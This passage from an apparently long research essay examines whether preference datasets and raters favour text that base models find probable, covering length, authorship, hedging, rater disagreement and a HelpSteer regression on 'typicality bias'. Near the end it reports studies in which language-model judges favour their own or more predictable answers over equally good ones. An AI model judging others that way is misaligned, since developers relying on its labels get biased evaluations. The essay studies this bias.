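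If responses can be any length, no sampler can draw whole responses in proportion to their per-token probability, because that would mean dividing each score by the sum of the scores of all possible responses, which is infinite. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by the size of the vocabulary, while even gibberish keeps a per-token probability above some small minimum. With a limit on length, the sum is finite, but nearly all the probability would go to gibberish close to the limit.

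Per-token scores can still help to choose among a few finished responses. SimPO uses them as its training reward, which Li and Xu describe as closer than DPO's reward to the quantity that guides generation. It is closer in that it drops the reference model, but ordinary sampling does not divide by length as SimPO does.

### Better ways to compare

The simplest improvement is to score only pairs whose responses are nearly the same length. Total and per-token scores then give almost the same ranking. HH-RLHF suits this well because most of its pairs differ little in length. However, the selected pairs may be unusual, since raters had to decide on something other than how much each response covered.

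Balancing keeps more of the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by length difference in steps of ten tokens, then dropped pairs until, for each size of difference, the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. Training reward models on the balanced data lowered their accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack Exchange, and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT result is close to the 50% expected by chance. The smaller training set may explain some of the loss.

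"A Long Way to Go" grouped responses by length into 20-token buckets and compared the rewards in each bucket before and after reinforcement learning. Higher scores within buckets accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from longer responses. The same bucketing would work for a base model's log-probabilities.

Regression can use every pair. A suitable model would be:

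log-odds that A is preferred to B = a × (difference in total log-probability) + b × (difference in length)

A positive value of a would mean that, for a given difference in length, raters favour the response that is more probable under the base model. Because b is estimated from the data, there is no need to assume that each extra token lowers the log-probability by the average amount. But the differences in length and log-probability are strongly correlated, so estimating a precisely would take many pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's regression on PRISM has this general form, with text features in place of log-probability.

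Another option is to cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one and compare the totals. This removes the advantage of late, easily predicted tokens. If the running example had the extra initial surprisal described above, the first 60 tokens of the preferred response would total 60 nats, exactly matching the rejected response. But raters judged complete answers, and the opening of a long answer may be mostly introduction.

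Singhal and colleagues applied their length controls to reward scores, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu applied theirs to human ratings. Neither analysis included a base model's probabilities. The ranking accuracies in the previous section control for length only by dividing by it.

### How much of the pattern length explains

Dividing log-probability by length raises accuracy to about 50% on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, so length can account for the entire shortfall on both. Per-token scores favor longer responses, but this bias hardly weakens the conclusion for HH-RLHF. If each response starts with an extra 12 nats of surprisal, then at the mean lengths Park and colleagues measured, the preferred responses would gain less than 0.01 nats per token from being longer. The conclusion is less certain for AlpacaFarm without a measured length gap.

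SHP's training pairs look similar, although accuracy there rises well above 50%, and some of the rise may be overcorrection. On SHP's test pairs, dividing by length removes only about three quarters of the shortfall from 50%, leaving accuracy at 43.4%. If the preferred comments are mostly longer, as the size of the rise suggests, per-token scoring should if anything favor them. The remaining 6.6 points therefore need another explanation, such as who wrote the comments or how they are written.

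The same bias is a reason for caution about accuracies above 50%. Li's high scores on RewardBench, for instance, could partly reflect length if the preferred responses there tend to be longer. Length is also confounded with authorship, because stronger models often write longer answers. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a different benchmark, short responses are more common among the rejected responses, which come mostly from smaller models.

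## Who wrote the responses, and in what style

The preferred comments in SHP's test pairs are usually less probable even per token, and base models' per-token accuracy is much higher on the synthetic GPT-J pairs than on HH-RLHF. Length doesn't explain either result, but authorship, style and disagreement among raters could all contribute.

Authorship is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Several teams have found that machine-written text is usually more predictable to a language model than human-written text. This can affect a dataset's ranking accuracy only if the preferred and rejected responses tend to have different kinds of author. In HH-RLHF and SHP, both responses mostly have the same kind of author.

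### How an author's habits affect probability

A response that a model generated will usually be fairly probable under that model, whether or not it is a good answer. For responses by another author, a standard identity gives the average surprisal, which is the negative of the total log-probability:

average surprisal under the model = entropy of the author's responses + KL divergence of the author from the model

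The entropy is high if the author might answer the same prompt in many ways, and the KL divergence is high if the author's answers differ a lot from the model's. Neither term measures quality. A doctor with a varied, personal way of writing and a chatbot that gives nearly the same answer every time could offer equally good advice, but the doctor's answers would likely still be less probable under the model.

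*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a training pair of this kind. GPT-5-mini wrote the question and the reasoning behind the preferred answer. The rejected answer was sampled from the model about to undergo preference training, so it is probably more predictable per token under that model than the preferred one. Both answers are factually correct, but the preferred one has 76 words in a fixed format and the rejected one has 253 words in the model's own format. The paper's method reverses the labels on such pairs, where the answers differ only in style.

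Most of the measurements below use perplexity, which is e raised to the negative per-token log-probability. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that perplexity scores one exact wording and ignores equivalent ones. A model might often make the same point in other words, so perplexity can make a good answer look less familiar to the model than it is.

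### Human and machine text under the same model

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) used language models to rewrite personal narratives written by people. The comparison is fairly clean because both versions tell roughly the same story. Under GPT-2, the originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop for GPT-5.4 corresponds to about 0.25 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, that adds up to about 50 nats, slightly more than the gap in the running example, even if both texts are the same length.

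But which model wrote the response matters a lot. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is about four times the gap between Gemini and the human writers.

Answers to questions show a similar pattern. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity than human answers under small GPT-2 models, in both English and Chinese. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low values, while human answers had a long tail that was very hard to predict. The difference also appeared in single sentences, so it probably doesn't come only from longer answers giving the model more context. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 had lower perplexity than human-written ones under two chat models.

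Concrete detail may explain part of this, because names and dates are harder to predict than formulaic phrasing. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 experts in language technology to tell human from machine text in nine languages. The human texts contained more exact numbers, names and dates, and they varied more in length, structure and tone. The machine texts were more generic and formulaic.

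*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned lower perplexity to its own text than to the matching human text in 54%, 64%, 80% and 99% of pairs on four datasets. If developers built preference data from these pairs and always labelled the human text as preferred, the model's per-token ranking accuracy would be 46%, 36%, 20% and 1%, no matter how good the human texts were.

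These last two studies used chat models, so their figures may not apply exactly to base models. In Chen and colleagues' results, the per-token accuracies of the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B differ by at most two percentage points on every pairwise dataset. But the two versions of Gemma-7B differ widely on the synthetic GPT-J pairs, where the chat version scores 57% and the base version 93%.

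A stronger model's text is not reliably more predictable than a weaker model's. In the Llama-3 measurements, GPT-4's text was typically closer than GPT-3.5's to Llama's own text in perplexity on the CNN news texts, but further from it on the XSum news texts. A preference for stronger models' responses could therefore raise or lower ranking accuracy, depending on which models wrote the responses and which one scores them.

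### Who wrote each side of the public datasets

The datasets differ in whether authorship can separate preferred from rejected responses at all.

| Dataset | Author of the preferred response | Author of the rejected response | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | A 52B assistant model | The same model or a close relative | Crowdworkers' choices |
| SHP | A Reddit user | Another Reddit user | Votes and posting order |
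| Stack Exchange | A user of the site | Another user | Votes and whether the asker accepted the answer |
| UltraFeedback | One of four models | Another of the four | GPT-4's scores |
| HelpSteer2 | Usually a language model | Usually a language model | People's ratings |
| Synthetic GPT-J | An unidentified model | An unidentified model | Not stated |
| GigaVerbo-v2, harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Which model wrote it |

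In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) divide HH-RLHF into three parts. About 42,000 examples come from a language model prompted to act as an assistant, another 40,000 from re-ranking several responses by that same model, and 22,000 from an early version trained on human feedback. Nearly 80% of the examples therefore come from one model with one prompt, so authorship can't explain much of a base model's ranking accuracy on data like this.

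People wrote both responses in each SHP and Stack Exchange pair, so a simple contrast between human and machine writing can't explain differences in probability within these pairs. A specialist's comment may contain terms that a casual reader's does not, and a joke may be popular because it is unexpected. Either could help explain why the preferred comments in SHP's test pairs are less probable per token, but neither effect has been measured yet.

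In UltraFeedback, the four models that answer each prompt vary, and the better ones presumably win more often. The dataset names the model behind each response, so one could compare the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses for a fixed pair of models. This would separate GPT-4's preference for certain kinds of text from its preference for certain models.

The synthetic GPT-J pairs stand out because base models so often give the preferred response the higher probability. GPT-J is an open model with six billion parameters, released in 2021, and the dataset's name suggests that it wrote at least some of the responses. If it wrote the rejected ones and a stronger model wrote the preferred ones, the result might show only that GPT-J's mistakes are improbable under base models. Chen and colleagues don't name the models on either side, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

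In some newer datasets, such as the GigaVerbo-v2 pairs from *Tucano 2 Cool*, who wrote a response almost determines its label. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the preferred response in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%), and language models supplied the rejected responses. If the perplexity results above hold for these pairs, a base model will give most of the expert answers a lower per-token probability than the rejected responses. Low ranking accuracy on such data would be weak evidence about whether the experts' readers like unpredictable text.

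### Hedging and refusals

Another possible explanation is that preferred answers are more cautious. A careful assistant says "it depends" or declines a dangerous request, and both are rare in ordinary web text. This explanation would hold if raters favored caution and base models assigned cautious answers low probability.

Raters seem to favor assertive answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several language models. They used hidden instructions to vary the tone, for example telling a model to sound authoritative, or uncertain and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The cautious answers received the lowest ratings, and perceived assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68.

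The correlation alone can't show that assertiveness raises ratings, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The cautious answers were also shorter, which could have lowered their ratings. But the raters' judgments of accuracy suggest a bias against caution itself. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in those written with no instruction about tone, while Hosking and colleagues, who checked a subset themselves, found fewer.

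So hedging should be more common among rejected responses, at least for tasks like these, where there is little to be uncertain about. The result might be different for medical or legal questions.

Refusals can count for or against a response, depending on the prompt. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues regressed overall ratings on ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other error, including factual errors. But for the harmful prompts in GigaVerbo-v2, the preferred response is the safe one, and the rejected response comes from a version of Qwen2.5-32B altered to comply.

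Even there, caution probably doesn't make the preferred response less probable in total, because the safe replies are much shorter than the compliant ones.

Oprea and Bâra looked for refusals in HH-RLHF and found nearly equal rates on the chosen and rejected sides, about 72–73%. These rates are implausibly high for the final replies alone. If the count covered whole conversations, an earlier refusal would appear on both sides of a pair and hide any difference between the final replies. The result is therefore weak evidence that refusals don't matter. A better reason to doubt their importance is that Chen and colleagues used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where a refusal is more often a failure than a success.

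How base models score hedges and refusals is a separate question. Li's lower per-token agreement on RewardBench's safety and refusal subsets is consistent with refusals being improbable, but the responses in those pairs also differ in other ways. The first few words of a stock apology could be unlikely and the ending nearly certain, so its per-token average could be high or low. Base models trained on recent web text may also have seen many chatbot refusals. A direct test would be to score the same answer with and without its hedge. Hosking and colleagues released their outputs, so scoring those with a base model would be an easy first step.

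### Formatting, jargon and tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They describe these as human choices, but Skywork's labels are mixed, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) classifies its preferences as synthetic.

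The rewriting experiment shows more clearly what people like. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so people must have chosen the list at least roughly three quarters of the time. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, and people liked it less in the rewritten pairs than in the Skywork data. Jargon may do well in ordinary data because it tends to come with expert content.

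A preference for lists could raise or lower the probability of preferred responses. The first list marker may be improbable, particularly in a conversational answer, but after "1." and "2." a "3." is almost certain. Lists also leave out many of the connecting words that are easy to predict in prose, which would lower the average probability per token.

Complex language more clearly raises perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) measured several short continuations under OLMo2-13B. Perplexity was lowest for a repetitive continuation and a well-formed but very simple one. It rose with subordinate clauses and a richer vocabulary, and was highest for a grammatical sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place. In the same tests, text from instruction-tuned models had higher perplexity because it was shorter and more complex, so machine-written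 text doesn't always have low perplexity.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the perceived complexity of an answer and its rated quality. Together, the two findings suggest that raters could end up choosing less predictable text because they reward complex writing, which is harder to predict. The two steps were measured on different texts, though, and the OLMo evidence consists of a handful of examples. The effect can't be very strong in HH-RLHF unless something else offsets it, since per-token accuracy there is close to 50%.

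Tone seems to matter little in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra report that being preferred has a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. Rejected responses were somewhat more likely to be highly toxic. Here too, the shared part of each conversation may have diluted the differences.

AI raters and people prefer different responses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, language models acting as judges chose the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The models also favored vague answers much more than people did. Vague text contains few names or numbers, so it should be easier to predict. If so, AI labels will agree with base models more often than human labels do, even if AI raters such as GPT-4 don't use probability to judge responses. This could contribute to the difference between UltraFeedback and the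 human-labelled datasets.

### How much disagreement among raters can hide

A general formula gives the size of the pull towards 50% from random labelling errors. If a base model agrees with the correct label on a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels are wrong, regardless of which response is more probable, the recorded accuracy is:

0.5 + (a − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

The error rate of the labels in HH-RLHF is uncertain, but the accuracy of reward models gives an upper limit. No model can predict random errors, so apart from sampling luck, a reward model's accuracy on the recorded labels can't exceed the share of labels that are correct. The ten models that Oprea and Bâra tested on the text alone reached 60–72%, which implies that at most 28% of the labels are wrong. The true rate may well be lower, because Havrilla and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy was still rising by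 about 1.8 points for every 10,000 extra comparisons.

Across Chen and colleagues' test and training samples combined, base models rank about 46.3% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly by total probability and 52.5% by probability per token. With 28% of the labels wrong, the accuracies on correctly labelled pairs would be about 42% and 56%. Even allowing for sampling error, these accuracies are unlikely to be close to the 61–73% that Li found on RewardBench. This assumes that label errors are random and equally common in all kinds of pairs.

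That assumption is doubtful, because close calls are harder to judge. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check, and raters scored them below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Raters agreed much less on subtle matters. On a scale that corrects for chance, their agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which they could see at a glance, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which they would have to look up.

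*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) found that UltraFeedback pairs with a larger gap in per-token log-probability under Llama-3-8B also had clearer preferences. The paper used the absolute size of the gap, so the result doesn't show whether the preferred response was more probable. It does suggest that when two responses have similar per-token probabilities, raters often see little difference between them, and the preference labels may be little better than random.

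Disagreement can also reflect taste. Wang and colleagues had ten people choose among texts in Chinese, Russian and Arabic, and they preferred the human text about half the time. They chose it most often on datasets where they could easily tell which text was human. They chose machine text in at least two thirds of cases on datasets where this was harder.

Wang and colleagues read this as a preference for machine text when its origin is unclear. But each choice offered one human text, two machine texts and the option to reject all three. Someone picking a text at random would choose a machine one two thirds of the time, so a human text that wins half the time is chosen more often than chance would predict. This weakens the evidence for a general preference for machine text. However, Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred model outputs to the reference texts, which included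 professionally written news summaries.

Differences between raters may matter more here. One of the Chinese raters had preferences quite unlike the others', and on emotional questions three of four raters preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited. If some people prefer the more predictable response and others the less predictable one, pooling their labels gives a ranking accuracy near 50%, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. The formula for random errors can't correct for this, because none of the labels is wrong. Computing accuracy separately for each rater would reveal such a split, but this requires a dataset that records who made each choice.

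## Whether raters favour typical text when quality is held equal

Ranking accuracy can't show whether raters like predictable text for its own sake, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in quality too, and a response that wins because it is correct may also happen to be predictable. Zhang and colleagues attempted a fairer test, comparing responses of equal quality, with HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. When two responses had the same correctness rating, the one with the higher per-token log-probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

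This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people prefer improbable text. The direction of the effect is probably right for ordinary assistant answers, but its size is much less certain because the analysis controls only for correctness.

### The HelpSteer regression

Zhang and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model and split the reward into parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability under the base model + a term that depends only on the prompt

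The weight α measures what they call typicality bias. If α is positive, raters choosing between two equally useful responses will tend to pick the more predictable one. For two such responses to the same prompt, the first and last terms cancel, which leaves:

log-odds that A beats B = α × (A's log-probability − B's log-probability)

To estimate α, they collected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and treated the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner. They scored each response by its per-token log-probability under Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM-4.5 Base. They then ran a second regression on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness ratings as a predictor.

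| Base model | Pairs | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All 28,283 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | All 28,283 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

An α of 0.57 means that a lead of one nat per token multiplies a response's odds of winning by e^0.57, or about 1.8, which gives it a 64% chance of winning. Based on the standard error, the 95% interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.71, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

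The odds ratios express the same result in terms of a typical difference between two responses. Under Llama, a response that leads by one standard deviation has 1.42 times the odds of winning, or a 59% chance. Zhang and colleagues also report that the chance of winning rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when a response goes from one standard deviation behind to one standard deviation ahead. In the running example, where the preferred response leads by only 0.1 nats per token, an α of 0.57 would raise its chance from 50% to just over 51%.

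On all 28,283 pairs, α is slightly smaller, but the odds ratio is larger because the responses are about twice as far apart as in the matched pairs. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by α gives the standard deviation, which is about 1.3 nats per token in the full set and 0.6 in the matched pairs.

Both spreads are surprisingly wide, given that the average change was only about 0.25 nats per token when GPT-5.4 rewrote people's personal narratives. A standard deviation above one nat suggests that some HelpSteer responses are extremely short, repetitive or garbled, and a few such responses can strongly influence a regression like this.

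The result fits reasonably well with ranking accuracies on other datasets. If the differences in the matched pairs follow a bell curve, an α of 0.57 implies a per-token ranking accuracy of about 57%, within the 54–62% range that Zhang and colleagues found. Accuracy on HH-RLHF is lower, at about 52%, perhaps because the two responses in each pair usually come from closely related models and differ less in predictability.

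However, the reward formula uses total log-probability, while the regression uses log-probability per token, so the regression's coefficient can't be used directly in the formula. With a coefficient of 0.57 on total log-probability, the 48-nat deficit in the running example would make the odds against the longer response nearly a trillion to one. Raters often choose longer responses, so the coefficient on total log-probability must be far smaller, and it could be negative.

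### Why people might like predictable text

Zhang and colleagues point to several findings from psychology. People come to like things they have encountered often (the mere-exposure effect). They tend to judge easily recalled ideas as more likely (the availability heuristic), and to find text truer and better when it is easy to process. They also examine information less critically when it fits their expectations.

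All of these are plausible, but the HelpSteer data can't show which of them, if any, are correct. Nobody measured how familiar the raters found each response or how easily they read it. A base model's log-probability is only a rough substitute for either. Legal boilerplate, for instance, is highly predictable to a model trained on thousands of contracts, but most people find it hard to read.

Hosking and colleagues found that people gave higher quality ratings to answers they perceived as more complex, which also fits poorly with the explanation based on ease of processing. Raters may like both familiar phrasing and sophisticated content, but then predictability would raise the ratings of some answers and lower those of others.

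### What equal correctness leaves out

HelpSteer's correctness scale has only five points, so two responses that both score 3 may contain quite different mistakes. Raters may also disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. If the more predictable response in a tied pair tends to be slightly more accurate, the regression's estimate of typicality bias will include the effect of that accuracy.

Coarse ratings could also hide some of the bias. If smooth, familiar prose makes a claim seem truer, as the psychological account predicts, raters would score its correctness too high. Matching on that score would then remove part of the effect under study and pair smooth answers with rougher ones that are slightly more accurate. In that case, 0.57 would be too low. Independently checking the facts in a few hundred tied pairs would show which problem is larger.

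Correctness is only one part of usefulness. An accurate answer can still be badly organised, off-topic or cut off mid-sentence. These faults often make text less predictable, and raters are right to mark them down. So α reflects both a preference for familiar text and a reasonable preference for text that makes sense.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had trouble making pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They used one small chat model, zephyr-7b-beta, and kept only finished stories of similar length. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made them less predictable by an average of 0.77 nats per token, and selecting the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories gave a gap of 0.18.

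But the less predictable stories were often incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, but in the next line the river has not existed for centuries. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The researchers judged the more predictable story better in six pairs, and chance alone would produce six or more about 14% of the time. The sample is tiny, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme. Still, a rater who chose the more predictable story in such pairs would often just be choosing the one that made sense.

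### Length as a possible confounder

Zhang and colleagues report no control for length in the HelpSteer regressions. That matters because per-token scores tend to favour longer responses, and so do raters. Length alone could therefore produce a positive α. To a first approximation:

estimated α = true α + (effect of length on the log-odds) × (extra length that goes with one nat per token)

Suppose that doubling a response's length multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5, and that responses one nat per token more predictable are on average twice as long. Length would then contribute ln 1.5, or 0.41, leaving a true α of only 0.16. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is probably too strong for long answers, where an extra hundred tokens barely changes the per-token average. It is more realistic for very short ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the one-word story "Silence" had a surprisal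 of 6.2 nats per token when they scored it without its prompt. Including the prompt makes such scores less extreme.

People can strongly prefer longer outputs. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs that the researchers had designed to differ in quality, and the better outputs were usually longer. In 300 follow-up comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse output to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length. They stress that this is not necessarily a bias, since longer outputs may really be better, but an analysis of human preferences that doesn't control for length is hard to interpret.

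HelpSteer would allow a better test with little extra work. Its raters also scored every response for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so one could add those scores and the length in tokens to the same regression. If α stayed near 0.5, the case that raters really favour typical text would be much stronger. I expect α to shrink but stay above zero.

 

There seems to be no independent replication or published critique of the regression yet. Zhang and colleagues presented the paper at ICML 2026, and later work already cites typicality bias as a known property of preference data. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) provides the closest thing to outside support. It uses expert ratings of machine-written news summaries and measures each summary's perplexity under a GPT-3 model. Summaries rated 5 for relevance had a mean perplexity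 of 6.3, against 7.5 for those rated 1. For coherence, the figures were 6.4 and 7.0. The experts therefore gave somewhat higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the comparison does not hold quality equal.

### Ratings across a wide range of probability

Before chat assistants, researchers studied the link between probability and quality because they wanted to know how to generate good text from a base model. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that the most probable text is often very bad.

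"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compared ways of continuing the openings of web documents with GPT-2 Large. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with a very high total probability, got stuck in loops, such as repeating the name of a Mexican university in a story about unicorns in the Andes. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the loop tends to continue. Sampling directly from the model's probabilities produced incoherent text that was less predictable than human writing. Human text was more predictable than these samples but less predictable than the beam search output. Nucleus sampling, which drops the least probable tokens at each step and samples from the rest, performed best overall in the paper's evaluation.

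Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how ratings change between these extremes. They chose 100 GPT-2 continuations covering a wide range of total log-probability, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 nats and then fell. Their printed examples show why: one at −229 nats is a jumble of names and fragments, one at −74 is a sensible sentence about an American football team, and one at −14 mostly repeats the prompt.

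Length probably doesn't explain this curve, because all the samples in the paper's main experiment have 30 tokens. If the rated continuations were also 30 tokens long, the curve peaked at about −1.9 nats per token.

In the same study, over 99.5% of ordinary GPT-2 samples had a log-probability below the curve's peak, so for nearly all of them, more probable text was better on average. This agrees with the HelpSteer result. Reaching the range where the relationship reverses requires a deliberate search for high-probability text, such as beam search.

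Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation for where the peak lies. Text is hard to follow when it carries too much information and dull when it carries too little, so good text should carry about as much as language normally does. This means its negative log-probability should be close to the model's entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the model's own samples. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples.

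They tested the idea on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, an older summarisation model. Five people rated each of over 3,000 texts, which were written by people or generated with several decoding methods. For the stories, the human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts had information content (negative log-probability) close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones were mostly much more probable than that. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had a significantly higher average rating than those outside it. The same trends held when information content was divided by text length.

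The ratings cover improbable text less well than probable text. Several of the decoding methods, including greedy and beam search, select for probable text, so it is unsurprising that many of the failures were too probable. A sample with more high-temperature text would have contained more failures that were too improbable.

Readers may value unpredictability more in creative writing than in other kinds of text. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) points out that literary theory has long treated uncertainty as necessary to creative work. If readers agree, their ratings of stories and poems should peak at a lower probability than their ratings of news summaries. The paper finds that models write with less uncertainty than professional writers, but that gap doesn't show which readers prefer.

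### How both claims can hold

Suppose that quality peaks at some per-token log-probability and falls off with the square of the distance from it. For two responses A and B, the difference in quality is then:

quality of A − quality of B = 2k × (peak − midpoint) × (A's log-probability − B's log-probability)

Here the midpoint is the average of the two responses' per-token log-probabilities, and k sets how sharply quality falls away from the peak. The factor 2k × (peak − midpoint) plays the role of α, but it varies from pair to pair. If the peak is at −1.5 nats, the more predictable response wins when the two are at −2.0 and −2.4, but the less predictable one wins when they are at −0.5 and −0.9. When the midpoint is close to the peak, the difference in predictability has little effect on which response wins.

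A regression with a single α averages over these cases. The positive HelpSteer estimate would mean that most pairs lie on the rising side, or that the pairs there have the largest differences. It wouldn't rule out a preference for less predictable text among bland, polished answers. Refitting the public HelpSteer data with an α that varies with the midpoint would test this directly.

The same curve could produce per-token accuracies near 50% if a dataset's responses lie on both sides of the peak or close to it. This may be what happens in HH-RLHF, but it hasn't been tested. The peak measured with GPT-2 doesn't show where the peak would be for newer models, which assign higher probabilities to nearly all text. Most of the failures on GPT-2's high-probability side were also repetition loops, which are rare in current preference data. It is still largely unknown whether raters penalise competent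 but unoriginal answers in the same way.

The answer can also depend on whether one compares single responses or collections of them. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) generated 50,000 responses from a preference-trained Llama 2 7B model, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They compared each response's reward-model score with its total log-probability under the model before preference training. The correlation was 0.38 across single responses, but across large resampled collections, average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93.

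This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups differs from the trend between them. In a model trained to the optimum under a KL penalty, a response's log-probability equals its log-probability under the original model plus its reward divided by beta (the penalty's weight), up to a constant. Over a large collection of samples, the average of that sum settles near a fixed value. If one collection has a higher average reward, its average log-probability under the original model must be lower. So a collection of text from a preference-trained model can score higher when it is less probable on average, even if the more probable of two single responses usually scores higher. These scores come from a reward model, and no person rated the texts.

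### Model judges and predictable text

Developers increasingly use language models to label preference pairs, and several studies have found that these models favour predictable text more strongly than people do. Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with the human experts' ratings of the same news summaries. The table gives the mean perplexity of the summaries at each rating. GPT-4 gave no summary a 1 for coherence.

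| Rating | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Relevance, GPT-4 | Relevance, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.03 | 8.42 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 5.51 | 6.26 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had about a third lower perplexity than those it rated 2. For the experts, the difference was 6%. GPT-4 is probably biased towards predictable text, rather than better at spotting good summaries that might also be more predictable. Its ratings also tracked the perplexity of the original news articles, while the experts' ratings did not. If unusual articles had led to worse summaries, the experts should have marked those summaries down too.

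Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern in conversations. They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues in which people chose between answers from two models. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity under the judge model, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four of six open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up.

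The study was mainly about why judges favour their own answers. At a given perplexity difference, most of the judges were about as likely to choose an answer they had written as one they hadn't. That suggests that these judges favour their own answers largely because those answers are more predictable to them. The comparison doesn't control for length, so some of the apparent preference for low perplexity could again be a preference for longer answers.

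Later studies support a partial role for predictability. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), responses from a judge's own model family had an average log-probability of −0.69 nats per token under that judge, compared with −1.38 for other families' responses. Adding predictability to a regression reduced the coefficient for family membership by 61%. The paper treats this reduction as descriptive, because a judge may find a response both predictable and good for the same reason.

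*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that judges' preferences depend on more than predictability. It compares how judges treat their own and other models' outputs within the most predictable quarter of outputs. Judges still clearly favoured their own work on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 means no favouritism, but barely did so on a health benchmark, with a ratio of 1.03. For judges comparing answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log-perplexity. In a simple linear model, that would account for 9–16% of the variation.

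### Whether training gives judges this taste

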